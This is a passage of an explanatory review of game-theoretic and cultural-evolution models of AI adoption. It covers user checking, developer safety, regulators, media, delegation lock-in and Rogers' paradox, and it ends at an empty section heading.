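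Bashir and colleagues find three states that can be stable. In each, all users behave alike, all developers behave alike, and no one checks. Either nobody adopts AI and all of it is unsafe, everybody adopts unsafe AI, or everybody adopts safe AI. Which of these states are stable depends on whether unsafe AI is harmful and whether the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

| | Penalty below the cost of safety (v < c) | Penalty above the cost of safety (v > c) |
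|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI is worse than none (μ < 0) | No adoption, unsafe AI | No adoption with unsafe AI, **or** wide adoption of safe AI |
| Unsafe AI is better than none (μ > 0) | Wide adoption of unsafe AI | Wide adoption of safe AI |

These conditions hold when no one would gain by changing strategy. If every user always adopts, a safe developer earns $4 - c$ and an unsafe one earns $4 - v$, so developers stay safe only if $v > c$. If all AI is unsafe, a user who adopts without checking gets $4\mu$, so she keeps adopting only if $\mu$ is positive.

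Wide adoption of unsafe AI is near-total reliance, but it isn't over-reliance as defined earlier. All the available AI is unsafe in this case, but a user would still do worse by refusing it, and checking would only confirm that it is unsafe. She would be better off, though, if developers made safe products. Likewise, people who refuse harmful AI are not under-relying, because the products on offer don't deserve their trust. The definitions compare the options open to one person, so they leave out losses that arise because the AI is worse than it could be.

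If $\mu < 0$ and $v > c$, the population can end up in either of two states. With $v = 1$, each user gets 4 and each developer gets 3.5 if everyone adopts safe AI, but they all get nothing if nobody adopts, so the no-adoption state is a case of lock-in.

### Where the two outcomes divide

Only always-adopters and never-adopters are needed to see how the starting point decides the outcome. The derivation here is a reading of Bashir and colleagues' payoff table, and the balance point it gives also appears in their list of resting points. Let $x$ be the share of users who adopt and $y$ the share of developers who are safe. A safe developer earns $4x - c$ on average and an unsafe one earns $x(4 - v)$. Safety therefore pays if

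$$vx - c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x > \frac{c}{v}.$$

A user who adopts gets $4y + 4\mu(1-y)$ and one who refuses gets zero. Adoption therefore pays if

$$y > \frac{-\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, $v = 1$ and $\mu = -0.2$, the thresholds are 1/2 for adoption and 1/6 for safety. If more than half of users adopt and more than a sixth of developers are safe, both shares rise to 100%. If both shares are below their thresholds, both fall to zero.

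When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on which population changes faster. Suppose only 10% of users adopt, but many developers are safe. Adoption rises because users gain from it, while developers give up on safety because they have too few customers. Under the replicator equation for both populations, adoption prevails if at least 38% of developers are safe at the start. If 90% of users adopt at the start, about 4% is enough. These figures assume that users and developers revise their behaviour equally often. If developers take much longer, high early adoption may fall before they respond.

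Checkers make it much easier to escape from the no-adoption state. A checker gives a safe developer ten sales and an unsafe one only one, so checkers reward safety far more than users who adopt everything do. If the only adopters are distrusting checkers and each check reduces a user's payoff by 0.5, the thresholds for escape fall from 50% to 14% of users and from 17% to 8% of developers. A new kind of AI product with a bad reputation could therefore recover if a modest group of users tried it carefully, even if most people still refused it.

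### How unchecked use undermines safety

The penalty can be smaller than the cost of safety, for instance because a regulator rarely catches unsafe developers. Bashir and colleagues use $v = 0.1$ in some of their examples. If $x$ is the share of users who always adopt and $z$ the share who check in any of the three ways, safety then pays when

$$0.1x + 3.61z > 0.5.$$

An always-adopter adds only the penalty of 0.1 to a developer's incentive to be safe. A checker adds 3.61, because an unsafe developer loses nine of the ten sales it could have made to her. If everyone else always adopts, 11.4% of users have to check before safety becomes the more profitable choice for developers. Those checkers also protect the users who don't check.

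This protection doesn't last if checking has any cost. Suppose half of all users are trusting checkers, the other half always adopt, and every developer is safe. With a checking cost of 0.5, a checker earns 0.24 less per use than someone who never checks, so users copy the higher earners and see no harm in doing so. After about nine units of time, the share of users who check falls below 11.4%. Developers who cut safety then earn more than those who don't, and unsafe products spread among users who no longer check. With a checking cost of 0.1, the same decline takes about 43 units of time.

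Each user's decision is reasonable at every step. She stops checking because the AI is safe and her own checks would barely have changed the developer's behaviour. But the AI was safe because enough people checked it. The benefit of a check goes mostly to other users, so people check less than would be good for them as a group.

One possible remedy is to compensate some users for checking regardless of what their colleagues do. With these payoffs, if 12% of users did so, safety would stay profitable even at the low penalty of 0.1. With a checking cost of 0.5, compensating them would take about 0.03 per use, spread over all users, while each use of a safe product is worth 4. A professional association could pay a few members to test the tools that all its members use, but it would have to keep paying through long periods when the testers found nothing.

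### Replicator results as checking becomes more expensive

Bashir and colleagues ran the replicator equations for all five kinds of user at several checking costs. At the lowest cost, most users became distrusting checkers and all developers soon became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled, with developers alternating between safe and unsafe while the always-adopt strategy was the most common among users most of the time. At a cost of 1, users stopped adopting AI and developers stopped making it safe. A version without the trusting and distrusting checkers went through the same three stages as the checking cost rose.

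These runs used $v = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$. By Bashir and colleagues' stability condition, wide adoption of safe AI isn't stable at such a low penalty. The runs therefore can't show how a population settles into that state, but they do show how far checking can make up for weak sanctions. When checks are free, checkers have no disadvantage and safety can last. If checks cost anything, even a long stretch in which all developers are safe will end once enough users have stopped checking.

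The three stages follow from the payoff table. Checking is the best choice only if safe and unsafe developers are both fairly common. If nearly all are safe, a user should adopt without checking, and if nearly all are unsafe, she should refuse. The range in which checking is best shrinks as checking takes more effort.

| Cost of a check | Share of safe developers at which checking is best | Average user payoff at the upper end |
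|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% to 93% | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 8% to 49% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 16% to 20% | 0.14 |
| Above 1.07 | None | – |

At the upper end of each range, users get the same payoff from always adopting as from checking. If 11.4% of users check at that point and the rest always adopt, developers have no reason to change either. Bashir and colleagues rule out such mixtures of always-adopters and checkers, but the payoffs balance with their value of $\mu = -0.2$. The cycles at a cost of 0.5 probably circle this point. If users only switch between always adopting and one way of checking, the average over a cycle equals the balance point, so only about half of developers would be safe on average. At a cost of 1, a small downward swing takes the share of safe developers below 16%, and users then stop using AI, which explains the collapse.

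The average share of safe developers in these cycles depends on the cost of checking, and the average share of checkers depends on the developers' payoffs. This limits what weak sanctions can achieve. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the share of checkers needed from 11% to 3%, but it doesn't change the average share of safe developers, because users respond to the harsher penalty by checking less. Lowering the cost of checking from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the average share of safe developers from 49% to 93%. Sanctions have a different effect once the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, because developers are then better off being safe even if nobody checks.

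### Finite populations and individual learning

Bashir and colleagues simulate 100 users and 100 developers who copy one another by the Fermi rule and very occasionally try something new, so chance plays a larger part. With a penalty of 0.1, most users never adopt AI if the only way to check is to check every time. Adding the trusting and distrusting checkers increases adoption at every checking cost. These two groups are the most common when a check costs less than about 0.2. At costs of 0.5 or 1 they lose their advantage, and most users always adopt if the penalty is high or never adopt if it is low. If unsafe AI is still slightly useful ($\mu = 0.2$), users adopt it even without these two strategies, and only a high penalty makes developers act safely.

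These results are averages over a very long time, so they don't depend on where a population starts. Even the no-adoption state ends eventually, because one safe developer's behaviour can spread by luck. With Bashir and colleagues' settings, the chance of this is about 1 in 2,900 each time a developer tries safety, compared with 1 in 100 if payoffs didn't affect copying. The starting point could still determine what happens over any period that matters in practice, particularly if developers rarely experiment.

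Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with Q-learning, in which each user and developer learns only from its own results. The penalty was again 0.1. Learners gave each new result a weight of 5% and chose at random 1% of the time. When checking deducted nothing from a user's payoff, users divided fairly evenly among the three kinds of checking, and developers learned to be safe. As the deduction rose to 1, more users adopted without checking, but enough trusting checkers remained to keep developers safe. At 1.5, more developers became unsafe. At 2, the constant and trusting checkers disappeared quickly, followed by safe AI and then adoption.

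Safety therefore survived higher checking costs than it did under imitation. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to the variety of behaviours among individual learners. An imitator is likely to copy the majority, whereas an individual learner may still be checking because it worked for them. Faster learning removes this advantage. With a weight of 20% on each new result, users switched to unchecked adoption sooner, and at a checking cost of 1.5 all developers were unsafe and nobody adopted. When these fast learners also chose at random only 0.1% of the time, the same happened at a cost of 1.

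With slow learning and random choice 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2, and most users adopted everything. Random choice alone would make about 6% of users check at any time, well below the 11.4% needed to make safety more profitable. The hot stove effect is a likely explanation. A developer that cuts safety and meets a checker loses most of its sales to that user, gives unsafe products a low score, and may then avoid them for a long time even though they would earn more on average. This would protect users from unsafe AI, but it is less likely to protect them from a large company with good sales data, which doesn't have to judge by a few customers.

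### What checks can reveal and whom they protect

The model's users probably check too much. Since developers never change, a user learns everything from the first check and gains nothing from later ones. A user who tried a product once, checked it and stuck to her verdict would do better than any of the three checkers. Even with a checking cost of 2, this would be the best policy whenever between 7% and 72% of developers were safe. The collapse at high checking costs happens partly because users don't have this option.

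A single check isn't enough because real developers change their products. Perret and colleagues include a player who cooperates until the partner trusts it and then starts to cheat. With the penalty at 0.1, a developer that did this after the first use would earn 3.86 from a user who checked only once, compared with 3.5 for staying safe. It would earn only 2.4 by cutting safety after three uses against Bashir and colleagues' trusting checker, who still checks a quarter of the time. Cheating this way would be profitable only if users checked less than about once in 28 uses after they came to trust the developer. Occasional checks are quite a strong deterrent in this example because the developer loses far more when a user leaves than it saves by cutting safety.

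Bashir and colleagues also assume that a check always reveals an unsafe product. If checks fail independently and each catches an unsafe product half the time, the share of checkers needed to keep developers from cutting safety rises only from 11.4% to about 13%, because most checkers still find out after a few uses. If each check catches it one time in ten, the share rises to 29%. But if everyone's checks miss the same fault, no number of checkers will make developers fix it. For example, an analyst who tests her assistant on past figures would never discover that it sends confidential data to a third party.

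Random matching is a stronger assumption. It means the developer can't tell which users will check, so it has to make one product for all of them. In practice, a company can often guess which customers will check. It might test the version it sells to hospitals that have their own evaluation teams but neglect the version it sells to the public, in which case the hospitals' checks would protect only the hospitals.

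Users in the model also can't switch to another developer. When a checker finds an unsafe product, she goes without AI for as long as she is matched with that developer. If she could switch to a safe product instead, a safe developer would gain the sales that an unsafe one lost, and fewer checkers would be needed to make safety profitable. Switching would help less in a market with two or three developers that all skip the same safety measures.

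### Sanctions that somebody has to enforce

In the model, every unsafe developer pays a fixed penalty $v$ on every use. It is better to think of $v$ as the average penalty across all unsafe uses, caught or not. If a regulator catches one unsafe use in 20, the fine for each caught use has to exceed 10 to deter a developer that saves 0.5 per use, which is two and a half times the revenue from that use. Deterrence also requires a regulator that wants to catch unsafe developers.

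*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who choose whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding when people adopt AI, and enforcement costs them money. In the basic version, regulators that don't enforce the rules always do better, because they receive the same funding without that expense. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules and developers stop complying, however severe the official punishment is.

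Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only for a time. Regulators enforce the rules while there are many unsafe developers to catch. Once developers comply, regulators lose the incentive to enforce and stop, just as users stop checking when their checks have worked. Developers then cut safety again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely while all users go on adopting AI.

Results are better when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. Careless regulators then lose their funding, so enforcement benefits regulators even when every developer complies. Alalawi and colleagues find that this can lead to full adoption, safe AI and regulators who do their job when enforcement costs 0.5 and each adoption brings 4 in funding, but that it fails when enforcement costs 5. Requiring a good reputation can then even reduce adoption if unsafe AI is still useful,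 because users wait for an approval that regulators can't afford to give.

The solution requires users to know which regulators are careful, and the model assumes they know this without having to find out. Judging a regulator may be easier than testing an AI product, since one regulator covers many products and often publishes its decisions, but most users still won't do it.

### Journalists as cheap checkers

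Journalists and other commentators can check an AI system on behalf of many readers, which saves each reader the effort. In May 2024, a Google search feature that wrote AI answers suggested adding non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The story spread from social media to newspapers, and Google adjusted the feature, which helped users even though hardly any of them had tested it.

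Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treat commentators as a fourth population next to users, developers and regulators. A commentator can investigate at a cost $c_I$ and always be right, or guess and be wrong with probability $p_w$. Users who follow the recommendations reward her with a benefit $b_I$ if she is right, and she loses $c_w$ in reputation if she is wrong. By their payoff table for investigations of developers, it pays to investigate if

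$$f\,p_w\,(b_I + c_w) > c_I$$

where $f$ is the share of users who follow recommendations. If $b_I$ and $c_w$ are both 1, half of users follow and half of guesses are wrong, an investigation is worth doing only if it costs less than 0.5.

Balabanova and colleagues keep $p_w$ fixed, which probably makes the media look more dependable than they are. If 95% of products are safe, a commentator who recommends all of them is wrong only 5% of the time. Her $p_w$ is then 0.05, and in the same example she would investigate only if it cost less than 0.05. Commentators would therefore investigate least when adoption is high and most products are safe, which is also when users have stopped checking for themselves.

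*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, uses a simpler model without regulators to test whether the media could keep developers building safe AI. Users can adopt everything, refuse everything, follow a free outlet that guesses, or pay for a good outlet that is right with probability $q$. Wide adoption of safe AI never becomes a stable state, and the population cycles much as it does in the work of Bashir and colleagues. When users follow the good outlet, developers become safe, so users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then spread until the outlet is worth paying for again.

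The good outlet needs a large audience if safety is expensive. With $q = 0.9$, a safe developer sells to 90% of the outlet's readers and an unsafe one to 10%. If each sale is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.2, safety pays only if at least 62.5% of users follow the good outlet. At an accuracy of 75%, everyone would have to follow it for safety to break even. In Bashir and colleagues' example, only 11.4% of users need to check, mainly because safety costs an eighth of a developer's revenue there and half of it here. Neither ratio comes from data, so we can't infer from these examples how many users would need to check in a real market.

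Path dependence is clearer in the media model than in the plots of Bashir and colleagues. In one pair of runs with identical payoffs, the population that started with 50% safe developers went through lasting cycles, while the one that started with 45% ended with no adoption and no safe AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried 1,172,286 starting points with a lower cost of safety, and 38.6% of them led to the same collapse. The good outlet had the same accuracy and cost in every case, but in more than a third of them too few users followed it, or too few developers were safe, at the start for it to prevent the collapse.

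In finite populations with some random experimentation, the collapse was not permanent. Users tried something new in about 1% of their revisions and developers in about 2%. Simulations that started with 100 users who all refused AI and 50 developers who were all unsafe regularly reached high levels of safety and adoption. As in the model by Frigerio and colleagues, random switching removed the path dependence. Here it lets a few developers offer safe products before there is a market for them, and it lets a few users discover that the good outlet can identify those products.

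## The argument that delegation to AI becomes locked in

In the media model, a little random experimentation was enough to move a population out of a bad state. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that heavy reliance on AI could be much harder to leave. Delegation means accepting AI output by default, with little or no checking. Careful users also use AI, but check its output whenever a mistake would matter. In Hila's account, people have good individual reasons to delegate, the resulting errors and loss of skill make everyone worse off, and by then anyone who returned to careful use alone would be worse off still. Some payoffs can produce this lock-in. But Hila mainly models delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a population ends up delegating wherever it starts, so early experiences don't affect the outcome.

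### Arthur's increasing returns

Hila builds on the economist W. Brian Arthur, who worked out a theory of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In Arthur's model, two technologies compete, and each improves as more people adopt it, for example because manufacturers learn from experience. Buyers arrive in random order and each make one permanent choice. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B.

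The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in an encyclopedia entry on path dependence. Buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each gets 10 from the one she prefers or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of the one she picks. At first everyone picks her favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random with each buyer. Once either technology is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer the other do better with the leader, so the lead can only grow. This takes about 400 buyers on average, and no one can know in advance which technology will win. A lucky early lead of ten buyers gives a technology roughly a 75% chance of taking the whole market.

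Small subsidies can't undo lock-in. When A is 100 buyers ahead, a person who prefers B still gets 8 more from A, so a subsidy for B of less than 8 doesn't change what anyone buys. Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Buyers then favour whichever technology is behind, and both keep a share of the market whatever happened early on.

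In this example neither technology is better overall, so the population is locked in without having made a mistake. Arthur gives another example in which the population does make a mistake. All buyers are alike, and each technology becomes more valuable as more of them choose it. A is worth 10 at first and 1 more after every ten buyers who choose it, while B is worth 4 at first and 3 more after every ten. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone after her. A is worth 19 to the hundredth buyer, but B would have been worth 31 to her if the others had chosen it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the order in which buyers arrive makes no difference here. A bad outcome is therefore not evidence that chance events produced it.

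### Hila's four premises

The first premise is that individuals drift towards delegation. Hila describes five ways of using AI, from accepting a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasoning to accepting output by default. People move between them depending on how competent the AI seems, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Fluent, confident answers make the AI seem competent and hide its errors. Hila adds that AI companies profit from usage, so they have an incentive to make answers seem trustworthy even when users can't easily verify them.

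However, only one of Hila's three typical paths ends in default acceptance, the one for people who mainly want to produce a lot. People who want to understand a subject and people who distrust AI at first end up delegating some tasks and checking the high-stakes ones. The drift alone would therefore leave many careful users.

Hila's next premise is that other people's delegation puts these careful users at a disadvantage. An analyst who checks her figures might finish three reports in the time her colleagues take for five, and her manager may come to expect five. Hila relies on Thomas Schelling's work on critical mass, in which each person joins in once enough others have. Small differences can then have large effects. If one person in an office of ten delegates regardless, another delegates once one colleague does, another once two do, and so on, all ten end up delegating. But if the person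 who needed one example needs two instead, only the first person delegates.

According to the remaining premises, errors later spread unnoticed through shared work while people lose the ability to evaluate it, so the quality of delegated work declines. It is also hard to stop delegating. Hila compares this to leaving an integrated software suite. A person may prefer a cheaper alternative with better privacy but stay because she knows the old system, her files depend on it and her collaborators use it.

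Hila offers no data or simulation to support these premises. The experiments described earlier give them mixed support, because chatbot users who got no feedback kept accepting bad advice, while doctors who got feedback rejected most of it.

### A payoff in which quality falls

Hila combines the premises in an amended version of Arthur's payoff:

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + rn$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who delegate, $P(n)$ is the quality of delegated work, $C$ is the effort it takes and $r$ is the coordination gain, or how much each additional delegator benefits the others. The part of the payoff that doesn't depend on coordination is constant in Arthur's model but falls in Hila's formula as delegation spreads. However, the text accompanying Hila's formula says that quality may rise at first and decline only after a critical point.

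Hila gives no payoff for careful use, so the formula can't show whether anyone would want to stop delegating. For illustration, suppose a share $n$ of people delegate, and the payoff from delegating is $0.9 - 0.4n + 0.5n$, where $0.4n$ is the loss of quality and $0.5n$ is the coordination gain. Suppose the payoff from careful use is $0.8 + 0.5(1-n)$, where $0.5(1-n)$ is the benefit careful users get from working with each other, for instance when colleagues record their sources.

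| | Nobody delegates | Two thirds delegate | Everybody delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of delegated work | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Payoff from delegating | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Payoff from careful use | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

If people copy those who do better, everyone ends up delegating when more than two thirds of the population already delegate, and everyone ends up careful when fewer do. The small model of accepting and refusing advice has the same kind of threshold. Everyone gets 1.0 under universal delegation and 1.3 under universal care, but a person who becomes careful alone drops to 0.8, so the delegating population is locked in. It isn't over-relying in the sense used here, because no individual would do better by checking.

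The decline would also be hard to notice. As delegation spreads from nobody to everybody, the quality of delegated work falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the payoff from delegating rises from 0.9 to 1.0. A person who judges delegation by her own payoff would conclude that it was getting better.

Falling quality makes universal delegation both worse and less stable. Without a loss of quality, universal delegation would have a payoff of 1.4 and be the better outcome. If the loss at full delegation were more than 0.6, rather than the 0.4 assumed here, a single careful user would do better than the delegators around her, and universal delegation couldn't last. In this example, people get stuck in the worse state only when the loss is between 0.1 and 0.6.

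This changes if careful users also suffer from other people's errors, perhaps because they work from colleagues' reports. If they lose as much as the delegators, the loss no longer affects the choice between delegation and care. The threshold is then 40% however large the loss becomes, so the population can remain stuck in a very bad state. Hila's argument is therefore strongest for work that many people share, and weaker where people suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

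Dividing quality by effort is questionable because it treats an answer that is half as good as equally valuable if it takes half the effort. That may be reasonable for a routine email, but probably not for a demand estimate that a firm uses to order stock. The division also makes the result sensitive to effort. The illustration sets $C = 1$, but with $C = 0.5$ and the same payoffs for careful use, delegation spreads from any starting point and everyone ends up with a payoff of 1.5, so there is no trap.

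### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Hila describes the choice between careful use and delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. The payoffs satisfy

$$T > R > P > S$$

where $T$ is the payoff from delegating when the other person is careful, $R$ is what each gets if both are careful, $P$ is what each gets if both delegate, and $S$ is the payoff from being careful when the other person delegates. Because $T > R$ and $P > S$, delegation always pays more, and imitation leads to universal delegation from any starting point where someone delegates. Everyone would prefer universal care, but it isn't stable. The outcome is bad for everyone, but it doesn't depend on the population's history.

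In the illustration, by contrast, both universal care and universal delegation are stable. Its payoffs are the same as those for randomly matched pairs with $T = 0.9$, $R = 1.3$, $P = 1.0$ and $S = 0.8$. A delegator does worse than a careful person when everyone else is careful, so this is a coordination problem. Hila includes a coordination game, but uses it to model whether a small group should disclose its use of AI and record where its claims come from. The illustration satisfies all the conditions Hila sets for that game.

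Raising $T$ from 0.9 to 1.4 turns the illustration into a prisoner's dilemma, so which game applies depends on what happens to someone who delegates when her colleagues are careful. She may do better by delegating, because she finishes early and they catch her mistakes. This seems more likely in a large organization where few people know who wrote what. Or they may ask for sources she can't provide and send the work back, which seems more likely in a small team whose members review one another's reports. A researcher could study this by comparing how delegators and careful users do in teams where delegation is still rare.

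The premises imply different dynamics. If delegation only saves effort, its advantage is much the same however many people delegate, so there is only one long-run outcome. If being careful is a disadvantage among delegators, there can be two stable states, but only if delegation isn't already the better choice when few people do it. Errors that harm everyone equally reduce welfare without changing anyone's choice. Lost skill makes delegation harder to reverse, as in the model by Lambiotte.

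Switching costs can keep a population at many different levels of delegation. If people in the illustration change their habits only when they gain more than 0.1, careful users start delegating only when more than 83% of people already delegate, and delegators become careful only when fewer than 50% delegate. Between those points nobody switches, so one office could stay at 55% delegation and another at 80% under identical conditions. Switching costs therefore preserve careful habits as well as careless ones. They favour delegation only if starting to delegate is easier than stopping, which is plausible if people have to relearn a skill before they can check the AI's work.

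The two games also differ in how careful use could be restored. In the coordination problem, an employer could persuade or pay slightly more than a third of staff to be careful. The rest would then follow because it benefited them, and the employer could stop paying. In the prisoner's dilemma, people would return to delegation as soon as the payments ended.

### A lasting minority of careful users

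Hila considers two other outcomes plausible. In one, called "stratified assurance", a minority of careful users persists because people want different things from AI. Some want to understand the subject, and others won't accept anything they haven't verified.

To include such people in the illustration, suppose a fifth of the population values careful work enough to add 0.3 to its payoff. When everyone else delegates, the payoff is 0.98 for delegation and 0.90 for careful use, or 1.20 for the committed fifth. Neither group gains by switching, so the population stays at 80% delegation. If more than a third of people are this committed, delegation never passes its threshold and everyone else becomes careful too.

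A smaller minority could also survive in teams of its own, and Hila thinks local discussion would help. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Hila argues that people who discuss what counts as proper use take on obligations to one another, whereas people who only see their colleagues' output tend to copy the delegators. Hila also recognizes that people may hide or play down their use of AI, which would make such obligations hard to enforce. Hila presents no evidence on whether talking about AI makes people more careful.

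Hila also suggests that universal delegation could become unstable if errors multiply until nobody can tell good work from bad. That instability would help careful users only if they could prove their work was better. Customers who can't tell the difference have no reason to pay more for careful work, and careful users still have to do the extra work of checking.

### Norms imposed by institutions

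Hila's third outcome, "high-integrity provenance", depends on organizations that require people to disclose AI use, document their sources and submit to audits. Hila expects such rules to appear once widespread AI use has visible effects on productivity and quality. The rules would change people's incentives, so people wouldn't have to become more conscientious.

In the illustration, delegation has an advantage of 0.2 when everyone delegates, so an expected penalty slightly above 0.2 makes careful use the better choice. The organization can drop the penalty once fewer than two thirds of people delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the same penalty is enough to end universal delegation, but the organization has to maintain an expected penalty above 0.1 permanently to keep people careful.

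An organization also needs a way to notice the problem. If it measures only how many reports its staff complete, it would see delegation as a success and might even reward it. Random checks, which also exposed unnoticed errors in the small model, would help only if the people doing them still had the skill.

### Would people stay in a state they could leave?

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with inferior products. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, and that people sometimes regret choices that were sensible given what they knew. But they argue that path dependence is a market failure only when it leads to an inefficient outcome that people could have known about and feasibly avoided. They think this is rare because anyone who can see a better alternative has an incentive to bring it about.

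Arthur's second example shows how this could work. If someone owned technology B, she could pay each of the first ten buyers slightly more than 6 to choose it over A, and each of the next ten slightly more than 3. After that, B would be at least as good as A, and soon better. The subsidies would total a little over 90, while 100 buyers would get 1,750 from B compared with 1,450 from A. She could recover the subsidies by charging later buyers more, unless A also had an owner who fought back.

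Liebowitz and Margolis also discuss the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats, which people often cite as a case of lock-in to an inferior product. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS offered longer recording times and was outselling it within months of its American launch. Betamax lost despite its early lead, and VHS was not clearly worse. Puffert nevertheless cites evidence that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. VHS may have won partly because it was a better product and partly because its lead reinforced itself.

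Foresight protects against lock-in less than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. They argue that if buyers know all the payoffs, and know that others know them, everyone choosing the better technology is an equilibrium. This is true, but in a coordination problem everyone choosing the worse one can also be an equilibrium. An analyst who expects all her colleagues to delegate should delegate too, because delegating gives her 1.0 rather than 0.8. Arthur also finds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

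David objects to their definition of avoidable inefficiency. If everyone knew they would gain from a change even after paying all its costs, rational people would hardly stay where they were, so the definition rules out almost all serious cases. He uses "lock-in" for a state that a system can't leave without an outside shock or a change in its structure, whether or not the state is inefficient. He also argues that a state can be too expensive to leave now and still involve a loss that people could have avoided earlier. For example, careful use might gain each member of an office 3.6 over the next year, while retraining costs 5. If only that year counts, it makes sense to keep delegating, even though the office would have been better off if it had never lost the skill.

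Private incentives have not always been enough to replace an outdated technology. British railways went on using small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons and equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of them were replaced. The change came only after the government nationalized both industries. Even so, Puffert notes that it is unclear whether the benefits would have justified the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier.

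Farmers who control pests with predatory insects face a problem closer to that of careful AI users. Pesticides drift over from neighbouring fields and kill the insects, so the method works only if nearby farmers use it too. A few neighbours might reach an agreement, but when there are many, persuading them all is too difficult.

For AI, the objection is most convincing within a single firm. The employer owns the work, bears the losses from many errors and can tell everyone to change at once. In an office of 20 people with the payoffs above, moving from delegation to care would be worth 6 units in total per period, which could pay for a lot of training. Across a profession, nobody owns the practice of checking, so nobody can subsidize it early and collect the benefits later. A company that sells checking tools might profit from promoting it, but other people would get most of the gain from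 fewer errors. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their claim to private markets and say that less is known about path dependence elsewhere.

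## Cultural evolution models in which AI learns from the people who rely on it

Hila expects delegation to become harder to give up as it spreads. But heavy reliance can also make AI advice worse, because AI systems get much of their information from people. If most analysts stop investigating demand themselves, their assistant has less recent work to learn from and its figures go out of date. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and habits change as people learn from one another, modelled this problem in people who copy one another decades before today's AI assistants. Recent papers add AI to these models and reach opposite results. Reliance limits itself if it mainly harms the people who rely on AI, but it can spread to everyone if it harms the whole group equally.

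### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) models a species whose environment keeps changing. Learners find out for themselves how to behave, which is accurate but takes time and energy. Copiers do whatever a random member of the previous generation did. A learner's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, but copiers do well while they are rare, because they almost always copy learners and so get recent information without the effort. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If a share $p$ of the population copies, copied information is on average $1/(1-p)$ generations old, which is two generations at 50% and ten at 90%. If everyone copies, no one finds out when the environment has changed.

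Suppose learners get a payoff of 0.7 and copiers get $0.9 - 0.5p$. The replicator equation is then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(0.2 - 0.5p).$$

Copying spreads when the share of copiers, $p$, is below 40% and declines when it is above. A population that starts with 1% copiers reaches 35% after about 33 units of time, and one that starts with 99% falls to 45% after about 30. Every mixed population ends up at 40%, so there is no path dependence, and most people still learn for themselves. At 40%, copiers and learners both get a payoff of 0.7, the same as everyone would get if nobody copied. This is Rogers' paradox, in which people freely choose an easier way of learning but on average end up no better off.

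The gain disappears because each new copier lowers the payoff for the other copiers. The average payoff is highest, at 0.72, when 20% of the population copies. But a copier then gets 0.8, which is more than a learner gets, so learners have a reason to start copying. At 40%, nobody can gain by switching, so no individual is over-relying, even though the population copies more than is best for its average payoff.

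Making copying more rewarding doesn't raise the average payoff. If copiers get $0.95 - 0.5p$, half the population copies and the average is still 0.7. If copiers' payoff stays at its original level but learners get 0.75 instead of 0.7, only 30% copy and everyone gets 0.75. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* gives the general rule that copying raises a population's average payoff only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. The paradox also holds when the population has age groups.

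Reliance that limits itself can still be near-total. If copying is free, Rogers' formula for the share of copiers is

$$\hat{p} = 1 - \frac{(1-c)\,u}{(1-u)\,c}$$

where $c$ is the cost of learning as a share of the benefit of knowing how to behave, and $u$ is the chance that something disturbs the environment in a given generation. With $c = 0.9$ and $u = 0.8$, as in Rogers' own illustration, about 56% copy. With $c = 0.3$ and $u = 0.01$, about 98% do. By Rogers' formulas, only 85% of that population behaves correctly, compared with 100% if everyone learned. The effort that copiers save exactly offsets their extra mistakes, but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off.

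Payoffs also vary widely around the equal averages. *Rogers' Paradox*, a textbook chapter, simulates populations of 1,000 in which the average payoff is sometimes above that of pure learners and sometimes far below it. When the environment changes, all the copiers are wrong at the same time.

Rogers treated the result as a puzzle, since human culture is obviously useful, and listed four things the model leaves out. Its copiers don't seek out successful people, favour behaviours that work, improve on what they copy, or consider how good the available information is before deciding how to learn.

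### An AI that learns from its users

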